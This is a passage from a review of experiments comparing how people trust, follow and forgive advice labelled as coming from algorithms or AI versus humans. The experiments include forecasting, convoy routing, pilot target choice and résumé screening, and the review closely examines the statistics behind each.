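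These ratings show that the label changes how people feel about a mistake, but they can't show a larger fall, because nobody rated the decision maker beforehand. Nobody had to rely on it afterward either. The nearest thing to a behavioral measure was what readers thought should happen next. They were more in favor of abandoning the algorithm (3.38) than of firing the human (2.44), but firing someone takes away a livelihood, so a gap would be expected even if people judged the two mistakes equally bad. When it came to staying with the company that used the algorithm or employed the human, the label made no significant difference. (For companies, *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) even puts forward the opposite hypothesis, that consumers will react less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human's.)

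In one comparison directly relevant to the perfect automation schema, some readers learned that such algorithms outperform humans at the task, and others that they do equally well. The two groups did not differ significantly in how acceptable they found the mistake or how negatively they felt about it. If disappointed expectations made people angry, the algorithm described as superior should have provoked more anger.

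A list of job candidates can damage trust even when it contains no identifiable error. *Trust in hybrid human-automated decision-support* (Kares, König and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people, mostly psychology students, imagined that they managed a company's staff. In the first, 170 participants received a preselection of 12 applicants from a pool of 52 men and 51 women. A human resources employee, an automated system, or the two together had made the selection. Either six or ten of the 12 were men, and all 12 met the job requirements. In the second experiment, 154 people judged a similar list of employees for bonus payments. Participants first accepted or rejected the list, as a behavioral measure, and then rated its fairness. They rated the mostly male lists as less fair.

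The table gives the share of people who rejected each list, worked out from the published percentages.

| Source of the list | Hiring, balanced | Hiring, mostly male | Bonuses, balanced | Bonuses, mostly male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29% | 43% | 14% | 37% |
| Automated system | 37% | 42% | 11% | 33% |
| Both together | 24% | 50% | 13% | 44% |

The skew raised rejections by 14 and 23 points for the human, and by 5 and 23 points for the system. It raised them most for the human and the system together, by 26 and 31 points, perhaps because people expected one to catch the other's bias. None of these differences between sources was statistically significant. But each percentage comes from only 22 to 38 people, and the hiring data are consistent with the skew raising the odds of rejection anywhere from less than a sixth as much for the system as for the human to three times as much. The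 experiments therefore give no sign that people reacted more harshly to the machine, but they could easily have missed such a difference.

The trust ratings show the starting-point problem in reverse. With a balanced hiring list, people rated their trust in the human at about 2.9 on a five-point scale and in the system at about 2.2. With the skewed list, trust fell by 0.46 points for the human and 0.26 for the system. That could mean people were more lenient toward the system, or that they trusted it so little to begin with that their trust had less room to fall.

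### Does reliance come back?

Telling a lasting loss of trust from a brief one takes more than one measurement after an error. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through ten rounds in which they forecast a river's water level and decided how high to stack sandbags. Everyone saw the same forecasts, attributed to an algorithm in one group and to an expert in the other. The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, but the other nine were good.

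Between the first round and the second, the weight of advice fell by almost the same amount under the two labels, with a difference of less than 0.01. This is weak evidence that the falls were equal, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.26 to +0.28, which is wide compared with the average weight of 0.36. The "before" measurement isn't ideal either, since people were looking at the bad forecast when they responded, and some may have discounted it because it looked wrong.

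From the second round to the tenth, reliance on the algorithm rose by 0.28 more than reliance on the expert. This difference was only marginally significant, but it increased to 0.32 and became significant when Leffrang and colleagues took people's initial expectations into account. It suggests that reliance recovers at least as well under the machine label. However, every group saw the bad forecast, so some of the rise may not have been recovery. Nine good forecasts might have raised reliance on the algorithm more than reliance on the expert even if the first forecast had been fine. In the X-ray experiment by Rieger and colleagues, trust recovered similarly for the AI and the humans.

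The timing of the error might explain why trust fell further for the machine than for the person in the hospital experiment but not in the sandbag experiment. The hospital computer had given five rounds of good advice before it failed. In the sandbag experiment, the failure came first, and participants had similar expectations of the algorithm and the expert beforehand, so the algorithm didn't start with a better reputation. The Berlin experiments don't fit this explanation well, since their advisers also had a good record before the mistake and trust fell no further for the machines. However, the hospital experiment could have detected a brief drop that the Berlin questionnaires came too late to measure.

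## Whom do people follow when a human and a machine disagree?

In most of the experiments on errors, people who lost faith in an adviser could only fall back on their own judgment. Sometimes, though, a second adviser contradicts the first. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) describes a mid-air collision in 2002 between a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane. The planes' automated systems told the first pilot to descend and the second to climb. An air traffic controller, apparently unaware of where the first plane was heading, told the second pilot to descend too. The first pilot obeyed the machine and the second obeyed the controller, so both planes descended and collided.

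### What a forced choice measures

In a two-adviser experiment, participants receive conflicting recommendations from a human and a machine and choose between them. Ideally, researchers swap the labels between participants, so that the content of the advice can't explain a preference for one adviser. Suppose a northern route looks safer than a southern one. Half the participants read that the human recommends north and the machine south, and the other half read the reverse. If 70% go north when the human recommends it and 50% when the machine does, participants follow the human 60% of the time on average. A researcher who always assigned the northern route to the machine would see an even split and conclude that people had no preference between the advisers.

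This design directly measures which source people prefer. Some people take almost any advice and others hardly any, but those differences matter less here because everyone has to choose one adviser over the other.

The ranking doesn't measure how much people rely on either source, though. When people must pick one of the two recommendations, someone who trusts both advisers completely can give the same answers as someone who trusts neither. A slight preference can also determine every choice, as it did when Dietvorst's participants bet on a model or a person.

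Disagreement also changes the task, because a person with two contradictory answers knows that at least one is wrong. With only one adviser, a person can accept the answer without looking further, which is the lapse central to Mosier and Skitka's definition of automation bias. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* reports that people give less weight to human advisers' estimates when those estimates differ, and that researchers haven't studied disagreement between humans and AI enough.

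Nor can we assume that people judge each adviser separately. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, gave people two aids at once in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The aids were two humans, two similar robots or two different robots. How reliable people thought one aid was, and how much they relied on it, depended partly on how reliable its companion was. (Ross also found that people were less likely to agree with a human teammate after an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error, which is the opposite of what the perfect automation schema predicts.)

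### Choosing a route for a convoy

Much of this research uses a computer scenario called Convoy Leader. In *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, Lyons and Stokes (2011) had 40 people choose routes for a military convoy with explicit guidance from a human and information from an automated map. Each person faced scenarios with a low, moderate and high risk of attack. When the risk was high, people followed the human less, which suggests that they relied more on the map. Yet they reported no difference in how much they intended to rely on the two sources.

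Pearson, Welk and colleagues (2016), in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, adapted the task for 126 students, who made one decision each. The map showed enemy territory and the sites of earlier bombs, which implicitly pointed to one of three routes. In a 30-second video, an intelligence officer recommended a second route, and neither source supported the third. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant.

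In this task the machine is always a map and the human is always a person talking, so the labels are never swapped. People can inspect the evidence on the map, but they have to trust what the officer tells them. If people turn to the map when the danger is greater, they may simply want to see the evidence for themselves. Pearson and colleagues concede that the map was not true automation, because it didn't explicitly take over the task.

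The two experiments seem to contradict each other about risk, but they tested it differently. Lyons and Stokes varied the risk and recorded choices, whereas the students all faced the same scenario and rated both the risk and their trust after choosing. Students who thought the situation riskier reported more trust in the officer, while their trust in the map did not vary with perceived risk. Some may have rated the officer more favorably because they had just followed the officer's advice. Pearson and colleagues also criticize the earlier experiment for its small sample and for possible inconsistencies in the human's recommendations between scenarios, which could have changed people's trust for reasons other than risk.

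Students who reported a heavier workload trusted the map less, but this result is less reliable because answers to the different workload questions were not very consistent.

The results may also differ because different kinds of people took part. *Confiance et biais d'automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024), a French study of military pilots, reports that Lyons and Stokes recruited their participants at an air base. Those participants were 36 years old on average, and 40% were in the military. Pearson's students were 19 on average.

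*Leading the Convoy* compares 126 undergraduates, apparently the same ones, with 29 members of US special operations forces whose average age was 38. The main difference was that a significantly larger share of the military group took the route that neither adviser had recommended. Given the near-even split between officer and map among the students, the published test statistics imply that about a third of the military group did so, compared with about one student in eight. The military group followed the officer about as often as the students did and the map less often, but with only 29 people the difference in map use could easily be chance.

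The military group also found the task less demanding and the situation less risky, with an average risk rating of 3.14 compared with 4.52 for the students. The military participants may have felt able to plan a route without help. If the program had offered only the two recommended routes, the researchers would have recorded these independent choices as reliance on one of the advisers.

*Who's the real expert here?* (2019) tested how strong people's preference is by varying both advisers' pedigree, or how expert they seemed, in a similar convoy task. People's bias toward the human reversed only when the machine had a far greater pedigree. They trusted the human more even when the machine also seemed close to an expert.

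This complicates the authority account but doesn't refute it. If people followed whichever source had the more impressive description, they should have followed the machine even when its lead was small. They may have doubted that a machine's expertise counts for as much as a person's, just as Hou and Jung's participants saw different levels of expertise in an AI and a worker with the same description. They may also have valued something besides expertise in the human. Either way, the trust people reported strongly predicted whose advice they followed.

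### When people ignore both advisers

Trust predicted whom people followed less well in the X-ray screening task, where Merritt and colleagues found that participants heavily underused advice from both the supposed human and the automated adviser. Among those who did take advice, people who liked the automation more than the human came to rely on it more, relative to the human, during the first half of the task. In the second half, neither relative liking nor relative trust significantly predicted whom they followed.

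The early result doesn't fit neatly with the authority account, because people can like machines without believing they are accurate. But the result comes only from people who relied on advice, and they may differ from those who didn't. Attitudes may have stopped mattering partly because people had by then seen enough of the advice to judge it for themselves. Marchand and colleagues summarize the same experiment as showing that choices favored the automation at first and shifted toward the human with experience.

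Some of the disuse may have been sensible. Suppose two advisers disagree on a yes/no question. Exactly one of them is right. If they are right with probabilities *a* and *b* and their errors are unrelated, then:

P(first adviser is right | they disagree) = *a*(1 − *b*) / [*a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*)]

When *a* and *b* are equal, the result is always 0.5. Two advisers who are each right 90% of the time therefore tell a person nothing when they contradict each other, and the person should go by their own view of the image. Marchand and colleagues give the reliabilities in the X-ray experiment as 50% and 70%. Advice that is right half the time on a yes/no question is no better than a coin toss, so when those two advisers disagree, the better one would still be right 70% of the time. Anyone who could do better than that unaided would have reason to ignore both.

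### Student pilots and operational pilots

Marchand and colleagues did not let participants ignore both sources. They recruited 37 student pilots aged 20 to 28 and 37 operational pilots and navigators aged 29 to 46, all of them men. Participants imagined attacking an enemy target close to friendly troops. The human adviser was a joint terminal attack controller, a soldier who guides aircraft from the ground, and the machine was an autonomous drone with AI. On each trial, the two sources supplied satellite images of different places that both matched the target's description. Participants had five seconds to choose one.

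Participants saw each source's reliability (20%, 50%, 70% or 90%) as a number and on a gauge. Everyone saw all 16 combinations four times, making 64 choices. The researchers designed the image pairs so that people were equally likely to choose either image. This serves much the same purpose as swapping the labels, since the content gives people little reason to prefer either source.

| Stated reliability | Students choosing the human's image | Operational pilots choosing the human's image |
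|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| Equal | 60% | 71% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

When the human and the machine were equally reliable, the operational pilots clearly preferred the human. The students leaned the same way, but their result narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). In both groups, the preference was about as strong when both sources were 20% reliable as when both were 90% reliable. Favoring the human wasn't necessarily a mistake, because by the formula above, each of two equally reliable sources has an even chance of being right when they conflict.

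A preference for humans or machines could do harm in the unequal trials, where one source was more reliable than the other. If one of the two images showed the target, a source with 90% reliability would be right in 79% of its conflicts with a 70% source, and a 70% source would be right in 90% of its conflicts with a 20% source. Participants had little else to go on, so the best policy was always to choose the more reliable source. Students rejected the more reliable source in 37% of trials when it was an AI and 24% when it was a human. The operational pilots did so in 28% and 11% of trials, respectively.

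People also chose the AI more often when its lead in reliability was larger, but the size of the human's lead made no difference. The convoy experiment on pedigree had a similar result.

Marchand and colleagues predicted that the older, more experienced group would favor the AI and that the students would have no preference, but they conclude that both groups preferred the human and that experience strengthened the preference. The evidence that experience strengthened it is thin. At equal reliability, the groups differed by 11 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 23. In the unequal trials, operational pilots chose the better source 17 points more often when it was the human than when it was the AI. The gap for students was 13 points, which was not significantly different (*p* = 0.69).

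There is better evidence that the operational pilots paid more attention to reliability. They chose the more reliable source about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for the students. They even chose a more reliable AI somewhat more often than the students did, although that difference alone was not significant. So their preference for the human didn't make them readier to overrule a better machine. (The test behind the overall difference treated each person's two scores as if they came from different people, so its *p*-value of 0.026 is only approximate.)

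It's hard to say what kind of experience would matter. The operational group was older and had also taken part in real missions of this type. To them, "JTAC", the usual abbreviation for the controller, was a job they knew, while the drone was part of a future combat system. They may have preferred a familiar colleague to an unfamiliar device, rather than humans to machines in general.

Marchand and colleagues also conclude that the pilots showed no automation bias, which is right if the term means preferring a machine to a person. But the experiment could hardly test whether a machine's answer would have stopped the pilots from searching for evidence, because they had five seconds and two images that fitted the description equally well.

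People can respond differently when they have only one adviser. In *Whom Do We Trust?*, Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023) had 48 people answer questions about wilderness survival while chatting with either a human researcher or a supposed chatbot that was also run by a person. Participants followed the chatbot's advice 64% of the time and the researcher's 31%. The label was not the only difference, because the chatbot replied in about 2 seconds and the researcher in about 12. Participants justified their answers in 75 messages to the researcher and 4 to the chatbot. Having to explain their answers to a person may have made them think harder about those answers and so abandon them less often.

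Amiot and colleagues cite a study of legal cases in which people agreed with an expert system's wrong advice 79% of the time, even though they also had an attorney's correct analysis. To find out how much the "expert system" label contributed to that agreement, researchers would have to attribute the wrong advice to the attorney and the correct analysis to the system.

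## How far does the label move numerical estimates?

Experiments with numerical estimates can show how far people move toward advice, as well as which adviser they favor. Most use the weight of advice (WOA), which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. People move partway toward the advice whoever the adviser is, so researchers have to compare how far they move under a machine label with how far they move toward advice from other people.

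### Advice from other people

People usually move their estimates toward advice less than they should. WOA in judge-advisor studies typically averages about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Logg and colleagues put it at 30–35%, below the 50% that would generally be best when the adviser is one randomly chosen person. Bailey and colleagues found only a slightly higher figure, 37%, for neutrally described advisers.

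This habit adds little error when the adviser is no more accurate than the person being advised. In the earlier crowd-counting example with an equally accurate adviser, a weight of 0.3 leaves errors of about 15.2, compared with 14.1 at the best weight of 0.5. The habit adds far more error when the advice is the average of hundreds of guesses, because most individual errors cancel out in the average and the best weight is close to 1.

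Psychologists have several explanations for this discounting, and all may be partly right. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes two. People may anchor on their first estimate and adjust too little from it, or they may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. In *Seeking advice*, Hütter and Ache (2016) develop the second idea and propose that people can reduce this imbalance in knowledge by collecting more advice. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with little trust in the advice. Logg and colleagues also cite overconfidence research showing that people rate their own judgment above their peers'.

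These explanations apply to machine advisers as well as human ones. People can't see an algorithm's reasons any better than a stranger's, and their first estimate anchors them just as strongly with either adviser. We should therefore expect people to discount advice under either label, and the machine label to matter mainly by changing how much they trust the advice.

### The same number from an algorithm and from other people

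In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the true weight. Some read that it was the average estimate of past participants, while others read that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

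Logg and colleagues then tried more subjective tasks. In one, people predicted where songs would rank on the next Billboard chart. In another, they predicted how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date, and how much the stranger would enjoy dinner with that person. In two further comparisons in the table, the human source was a single person.

| Task (participants compared) | Human source | WOA, human label | WOA, algorithm label | Effect size in standard deviations |
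|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight (202) | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Song ranks (215) | Combined forecasts of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Romantic attraction (286) | Estimate by 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Body weight, students (102) | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Another visual estimate (671) | One person picked from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

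The effect size for songs is calculated from the published test statistic. It looks unusually large because each person's score averages ten forecasts, which removes much of the random variation. The raw difference in WOA, 0.16, is close to the others.

The algorithm label raised the weight people gave the advice by 0.10 to 0.16 in all five comparisons. In the body-weight experiment, people's confidence that they were within ten pounds of the right answer also rose more, by 8.6 points out of 100 after advice labeled as an algorithm's, compared with 4.5 points after the same advice labeled as other people's. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to give the advice labeled *human* 0.14 more weight.

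These differences don't establish that people favored machines more than the descriptions justified. In the last experiment in the table, participants read that the human advice came from one person, while the algorithm's advice was based on 314 people's estimates. One person's estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, and an average of 314 should get a weight near 1. Participants underweighted the human's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66. The descriptions justified giving the algorithm's advice about 0.50 more weight than the human's, but participants gave it only 0.10 more.

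Other results in the table also suggest that people respond weakly to how much information lies behind the advice. In the body-weight task, participants gave a weight of 0.30 to a group's average guess and 0.35 to a single participant's guess. The small difference means little because the figures come from different samples, but the group average should have received far more weight.

The preference looks much stronger when people choose between sources. In a task on ranking US states by airline passengers, Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would determine a bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's estimate, and by 66% when it was their own. Both groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in themselves than in another participant. Overconfidence can therefore look like distrust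 of algorithms when an experiment only lets people choose between their own answer and a machine's.

### People who forecast for a living

Logg and colleagues also recruited 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees and contractors, and compared them with 301 online participants. Both groups repeated the body-weight task and estimated the chances that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric vehicles in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and that the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017.

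The online participants gave more weight to advice with the algorithm label. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, and their WOA was below the usual 0.3. The label effect differed significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.025). But about 35 professionals per label is too few to rule out a label effect among them. The groups also differed in ways besides expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the online sample.

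Under the algorithm label, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants', and Logg and colleagues attribute this to the professionals ignoring the advice. That may be right on average, but the advice was not always worth following. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed on December 29. On Logg and colleagues' error measure, which runs from 0 to 2, that advice scored 1.55, while an answer of 50% would have scored 0.5. A professional who ignored the advice on that question may have been more accurate as a result.

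### When the human is an expert

The preference can reverse when the human source is an expert. Önkal and colleagues (2009) gave people the same stock-price forecasts as advice, attributed either to a human expert or to a statistical method. People adjusted their own forecasts more when they thought the advice came from the expert.

Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that differences in procedure might explain such contradictions. In earlier studies where people predicted an outcome from a set of cues, they chose between a human's forecast and an algorithm's, and preferred the algorithm's when they had received no feedback. In studies where people extended a series of past values, such as stock prices, they received forecasts as advice and preferred the human's. The two groups of studies therefore differed in both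 the type of task and how researchers measured preference.

Neither difference can fully explain the contrast between the results of Önkal's and Logg's groups. The song experiment also showed people a graph of past values along with the advice, yet they gave more weight to the algorithm. A more obvious difference is that the human source was an expert in the work of Önkal's group and a crowd of ordinary participants in that of Logg's. Hou and Jung found that changing the human source can be enough to reverse the preference.

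People don't always give much more weight to advice from a human expert than to advice from a machine. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people who revised forecasts had an average weight of advice (WOA) of 0.44 with a human expert and 0.41 with a personal AI assistant. This is weaker evidence about labels than the experiments with identical advice, because it compares whole arrangements of advisers and tasks rather than only the label.

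The same experiment shows why WOA levels from different studies are hard to compare. When its researchers estimated the weights by regression instead of averaging individual ratios, they got 0.55 for both sources. This raised the weight by 0.11 for the expert and 0.14 for the AI, about as much as the algorithm label raised it in Logg and colleagues' experiments. Comparing two labels within one experiment is therefore safer than comparing a machine's weight in one study with a human's in another.

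### Harder questions

Bogert and colleagues asked participants to count people in photographs. As might be expected, participants relied more on advice from both the crowd and the algorithm when the question was harder, and the increase was slightly larger for the algorithm. Each person saw only one label in the experiment in the table's first row, and both labels in the experiments in the other two rows.

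| Advice | Extra weight for the algorithm label | Further increase on hard photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct, one label | 0.108 | 0.036 |
| Always correct, both labels | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| Half correct, half double the true count | 0.059 | 0.037 |

The further increase is small but very consistent. The figures for the overall label effect are less comparable because their statistical models include different terms. In the second experiment, the label effect was no longer significant once the model accounted for difficulty. But the estimate for easy photographs was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.067, so the data are consistent with anything from no preference to one as large as the average for the whole experiment. Bogert and colleagues' conclusion that hard photographs alone produced the preference for the algorithm is therefore too strong.

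The difficulty of a photograph mattered more than the label. In the simplest model of the first experiment, people gave advice 0.15 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, whether it was labelled human or machine.

The algorithm's extra gain may arise partly because people expect hard photographs to increase other people's errors more than an algorithm's. Suppose someone expects errors on an easy photograph to have a standard deviation of 20 for both themselves and the crowd, and 15 for the algorithm. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight on the advice is 0.50 for the crowd and 0.64 for the algorithm. If they expect a hard photograph to double their own errors and the crowd's but leave the algorithm's unchanged, the best weight stays at 0.50 for the crowd and rises to 0.88 for the algorithm. If they expected the algorithm's errors to double too, neither weight would change.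 Bogert and colleagues did not measure these expectations, so the explanation remains untested.

The algorithm lost some of its advantage when its advice was wrong. When the advice was double the true count, people gave it less weight, by about 0.11 if it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 if it came from the algorithm. This is another sign that people were judging the number as well as the label.

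### Whether people move and how far

A higher average WOA could mean that more people use the advice, or that those who use it move further toward it. Vodrahalli and colleagues, who described both sources as 80% accurate, measured these two effects separately. They also asked participants whether an AI or the average person would do better at the task.

| Task | Source most people thought better | Label under which people revised more often | Gain in accuracy, AI label | Gain in accuracy, human label |
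|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | AI (67%) | AI | 11.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Identifying cities | AI (62%) | AI | 6.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Judging income from census data | AI (66%) | AI | 3.5 points | 2.4 points |
| Detecting sarcasm | Average person (80%) | Human | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |

The preferred label changed with people's beliefs, even though the human source was always the average of other people's answers. This is good evidence for the authority account, because a general liking for machines would have favored the AI on sarcasm too. But there were only four tasks, and if the direction were random, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance of it matching the majority's belief on all of them.

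Vodrahalli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two labels in how far people moved their answers when they revised them. They interpret this as evidence that the source affects whether people use advice but not how they use it. But although random assignment makes the full groups comparable, the subsets who chose to revise may still differ. An AI label might persuade some reluctant people to make a small change and lead others to move further than they would have for a human label. The average movement among revisers could then be the same under both labels, even though the AI label had increased many people's movement. The researchers also counted a difference as significant only if its *p*-value was below 0.01, which makes a modest difference easy to miss.

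Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, applied the same two-stage approach to a task in which students estimated how much of a news article a human had written. The source affected both whether students used the advice and how far they moved their estimates toward it. ChatGPT and the students' peers gave different estimates of unequal quality, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the label from that of the advice. Even so, it suggests that the label may sometimes still affect how far people move after they decide to use advice.

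In 2026, Kovach and colleagues reanalyzed the data from Vodrahalli's four tasks. They plotted people's final beliefs against their first ones, separately for each label and for different strengths of advice. The patterns were similar across labels, which the researchers call "suggestive evidence" that people may not update differently when only the label changes.

This result is compatible with the first one. The label had a limited effect on how often people revised, and that effect is harder to see when the graph includes everyone who did not revise. If the plot pools the four tasks, as it appears to, the human label's advantage on sarcasm would also offset part of the AI label's advantage elsewhere. The similar-looking curves support the claim that people process advice in broadly the same way under both labels, but not that the label has no effect.

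In Kovach and colleagues' own experiment, people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, and all the advice they received carried an AI label. In one of the researchers' models, people who rated the AI as ten percentage points more accurate gave its advice about 0.034 more weight. If that relationship were causal, a label that raised expected accuracy by 20 points would add only about 0.07 to the weight. But the researchers asked about accuracy after the task, so people may have rated the AI highly because they had followed its advice.

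### Forecasts for the Olympics

Wunderlich and colleagues also compared an AI label with a human expert label, using Olympic forecasts. Estimates were 4.75 percentage points higher after a high number than after a low one. This gap was slightly larger under the AI label, but the difference was not significant.

These gaps are easier to compare with the other experiments when expressed as weights. The high and low numbers were about 15 points apart, so a gap of 4.75 points is a weight of about 0.32. This is close to the usual WOA for human advice, even though these participants had not written down a first estimate. The weight was about 0.36 under the AI label and 0.27 under the expert label.

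The difference between those weights is about 0.09, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.21. That range includes both zero and every label effect in the tables for Logg's and Bogert's experiments, so the Olympic experiment doesn't contradict their results. It is about as consistent with a label effect of 0.15 as with no effect.

Wunderlich and colleagues may not have tested people's reliance on the forecasts as fully as they intended. Participants who saw no forecast gave estimates about as high as those given after a high forecast, apparently because they overlooked the chance of a draw. Most of the 4.75-point gap therefore came from low forecasts lowering estimates. Participants also had nothing to gain from accurate estimates, and some may not have believed the labels.

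The labels had a clearer effect on confidence. On a scale from 1 to 6, people were about 0.1 points more confident under the AI label than under the expert label, a statistically significant difference. But nearly all of it came from field hockey, where confidence was 0.29 points higher under the AI label. It was 0.02 points higher in football and 0.04 points lower in handball. Wunderlich and colleagues also assumed in their model that the label affects everyone's confidence equally, which can make an average effect look more certain than it is. The result fits the larger rise in confidence that Logg and colleagues found with an algorithm, but it gives little reason to expect the same effect in every sport.

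### Stated preferences

When Wunderlich and colleagues asked at the end which information had been most helpful, 29% of participants named the expert, 17% named the AI, and about half said neither had helped. The participants' estimates, however, had leaned slightly toward the AI. The gaps between estimates after high and low numbers can be calculated separately for each group.

| Information called most helpful | Gap under the AI label | Gap under the expert label |
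|---|---|---|
| AI | 11.3 points | 6.0 points |
| Expert | 6.0 points | 5.8 points |
| Neither | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |

People who called the expert most helpful followed the AI just as much. Those who called the AI most helpful followed it more, but the question came last, so some may have named the AI because they noticed themselves agreeing with it. People who said neither source had helped still moved an average of 2.7 points. Wunderlich and colleagues suggest hindsight bias as the explanation, in which people look at their final answer and assume they would have reached it anyway.

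In two experiments reported in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) compared people's stated preferences for advice with their use of it. People said they preferred human advice about politics and algorithmic advice about economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used a piece of advice. Asking people whether they prefer advice from a human or a machine may therefore reveal little about how far a machine's estimate will move their own.

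Beliefs about the source may still matter despite this mismatch. Asking people which source they prefer is different from asking which is more accurate, and in Vodrahalli's experiment the majority's answer to the accuracy question matched the direction of the label effect. Someone may prefer to hear from a human because a person can explain a forecast, and still expect a program's number to be closer.

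### The movement that all labels share

When people moved toward a machine's number, they would have moved most of that distance under a human label too. In Logg and colleagues' five comparisons, people gave human advice 57% to 71% of the weight they gave the same advice from an algorithm. In the Olympic experiment, they gave the expert's advice 76% of the weight they gave the AI's. People moved about a third of the way toward advice under either label, and the label usually raised or lowered the advice's weight by 0.06 to 0.16.

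People have beliefs about the human source too, so we can't attribute all of the movement shared by both labels to anchoring. The following two invented cases would give identical results. In both, people have already made their own estimates, so saved effort doesn't contribute to the movement.

| Part of the weight | Mostly anchoring | Mostly beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Having seen the number | 0.30 | 0.10 |
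| Beliefs about the human | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Beliefs about the machine | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Total under the human label | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Total under the machine label | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The label effect is 0.12 in both cases, but anchoring accounts for all of the shared movement in one and a third of it in the other. In experiments by Hütter and Fiedler, arbitrary numbers had some influence, but less than advice did, which suggests that anchoring actually accounts for somewhere between a third and all of it.

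In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis of studies of human advisers, information suggesting how good the advice was was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave it. The weight was 0.16 higher for advisers described as high quality than for those described as low quality, which matches the largest difference that the word "algorithm" made in Logg and colleagues' experiments. The authority account would predict this if people treat a machine label as one more description of how good the adviser is. People still moved about a third of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested poor advice, so a label that lowers people's opinion of a source may leave much of its influence intact.

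## Does a machine label make people accept more wrong advice?

A machine label that makes people rely more on advice does no harm while the advice is right. The danger lies in what happens when the advice is wrong, so the quantity to look for is:

Extra errors = P(accept wrong advice | machine label) − P(accept wrong advice | human label)

Plenty of research looks only at how people respond to advice from a machine, without testing the same advice from a person. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Wharton School paper in which people adopted a computer's answers without much thought. They did better when the software was right and significantly worse when it was wrong. That harm is real, but the same people might have done just as badly if a confident colleague had given them the same answers.

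In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) paid participants according to their decisions. Participants followed AI advice even when it contradicted the available information or their own judgment, and doing so often harmed third parties.

People may make more errors when the same advice has a machine label than when it has a human one, which would suggest that they treat machine advice differently. They may make about as many errors under both labels. Or they may accept wrong advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, in which case the label may matter only for some advice.

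### Screening résumés

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test outside medicine. Participants played a recruiter looking for a head of quality management at a car company. They had 45 seconds to check each of 16 two-page résumés against a list of criteria. Half of the applicants met the criteria. One group worked alone. Another read that a new colleague, Julia Schmid, had already screened the résumés. A third read the same about AI-Hire, a program the company had recently introduced. The advice given to the second and third groups was wrong for four of the résumés.

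Cecil and colleagues ran the experiment with 370 students and then with 242 human resources (HR) staff. Without advice, both groups made the wrong decision about 32% of the time. With wrong advice, the error rate rose to 42% among students and 44% among HR staff.

Readers can calculate the rate for each label from the published regression models. These rates apply to a typical participant and a typical résumé, so they differ slightly from the raw averages.

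| | Students, AI label | Students, human label | HR staff, AI label | HR staff, human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice | 45% | 38% | 45% | 42% |
| Accepted right advice | 74% | 76% | 75% | 72% |

I think the table suggests something closer to the opposite of algorithm aversion among the students. Cecil and colleagues interpret the students' results as a slight tendency toward aversion, because students made better decisions with the human label and seemed to benefit less from the AI's advice.

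Their significant label effect (*p* = 0.031) applies only to wrong advice, because the model includes an interaction between label and accuracy, and wrong advice was the baseline condition. Students were more likely to follow wrong advice from AI-Hire than the same advice from Ms. Schmid.

The evidence that a machine label makes people accept more wrong advice is fragile. The effect was no longer significant once Cecil and colleagues controlled for participants' attitudes to AI, experience and similar traits, and among the HR staff it was smaller and could easily be due to chance. In the two experiments combined, the odds of rejecting wrong advice were about 1.26 times as high under the human label as under the machine label, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.55. The machine label may well have added some errors, but wrong advice made decisions worse under both labels.

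In three further experiments that used only AI advice, Cecil and colleagues tried to help people spot the mistakes. They highlighted the words that had supposedly influenced the program, removed the time limit, or showed a bar for each criterion. People still made the wrong decision 37% to 39% of the time when the advice was wrong.

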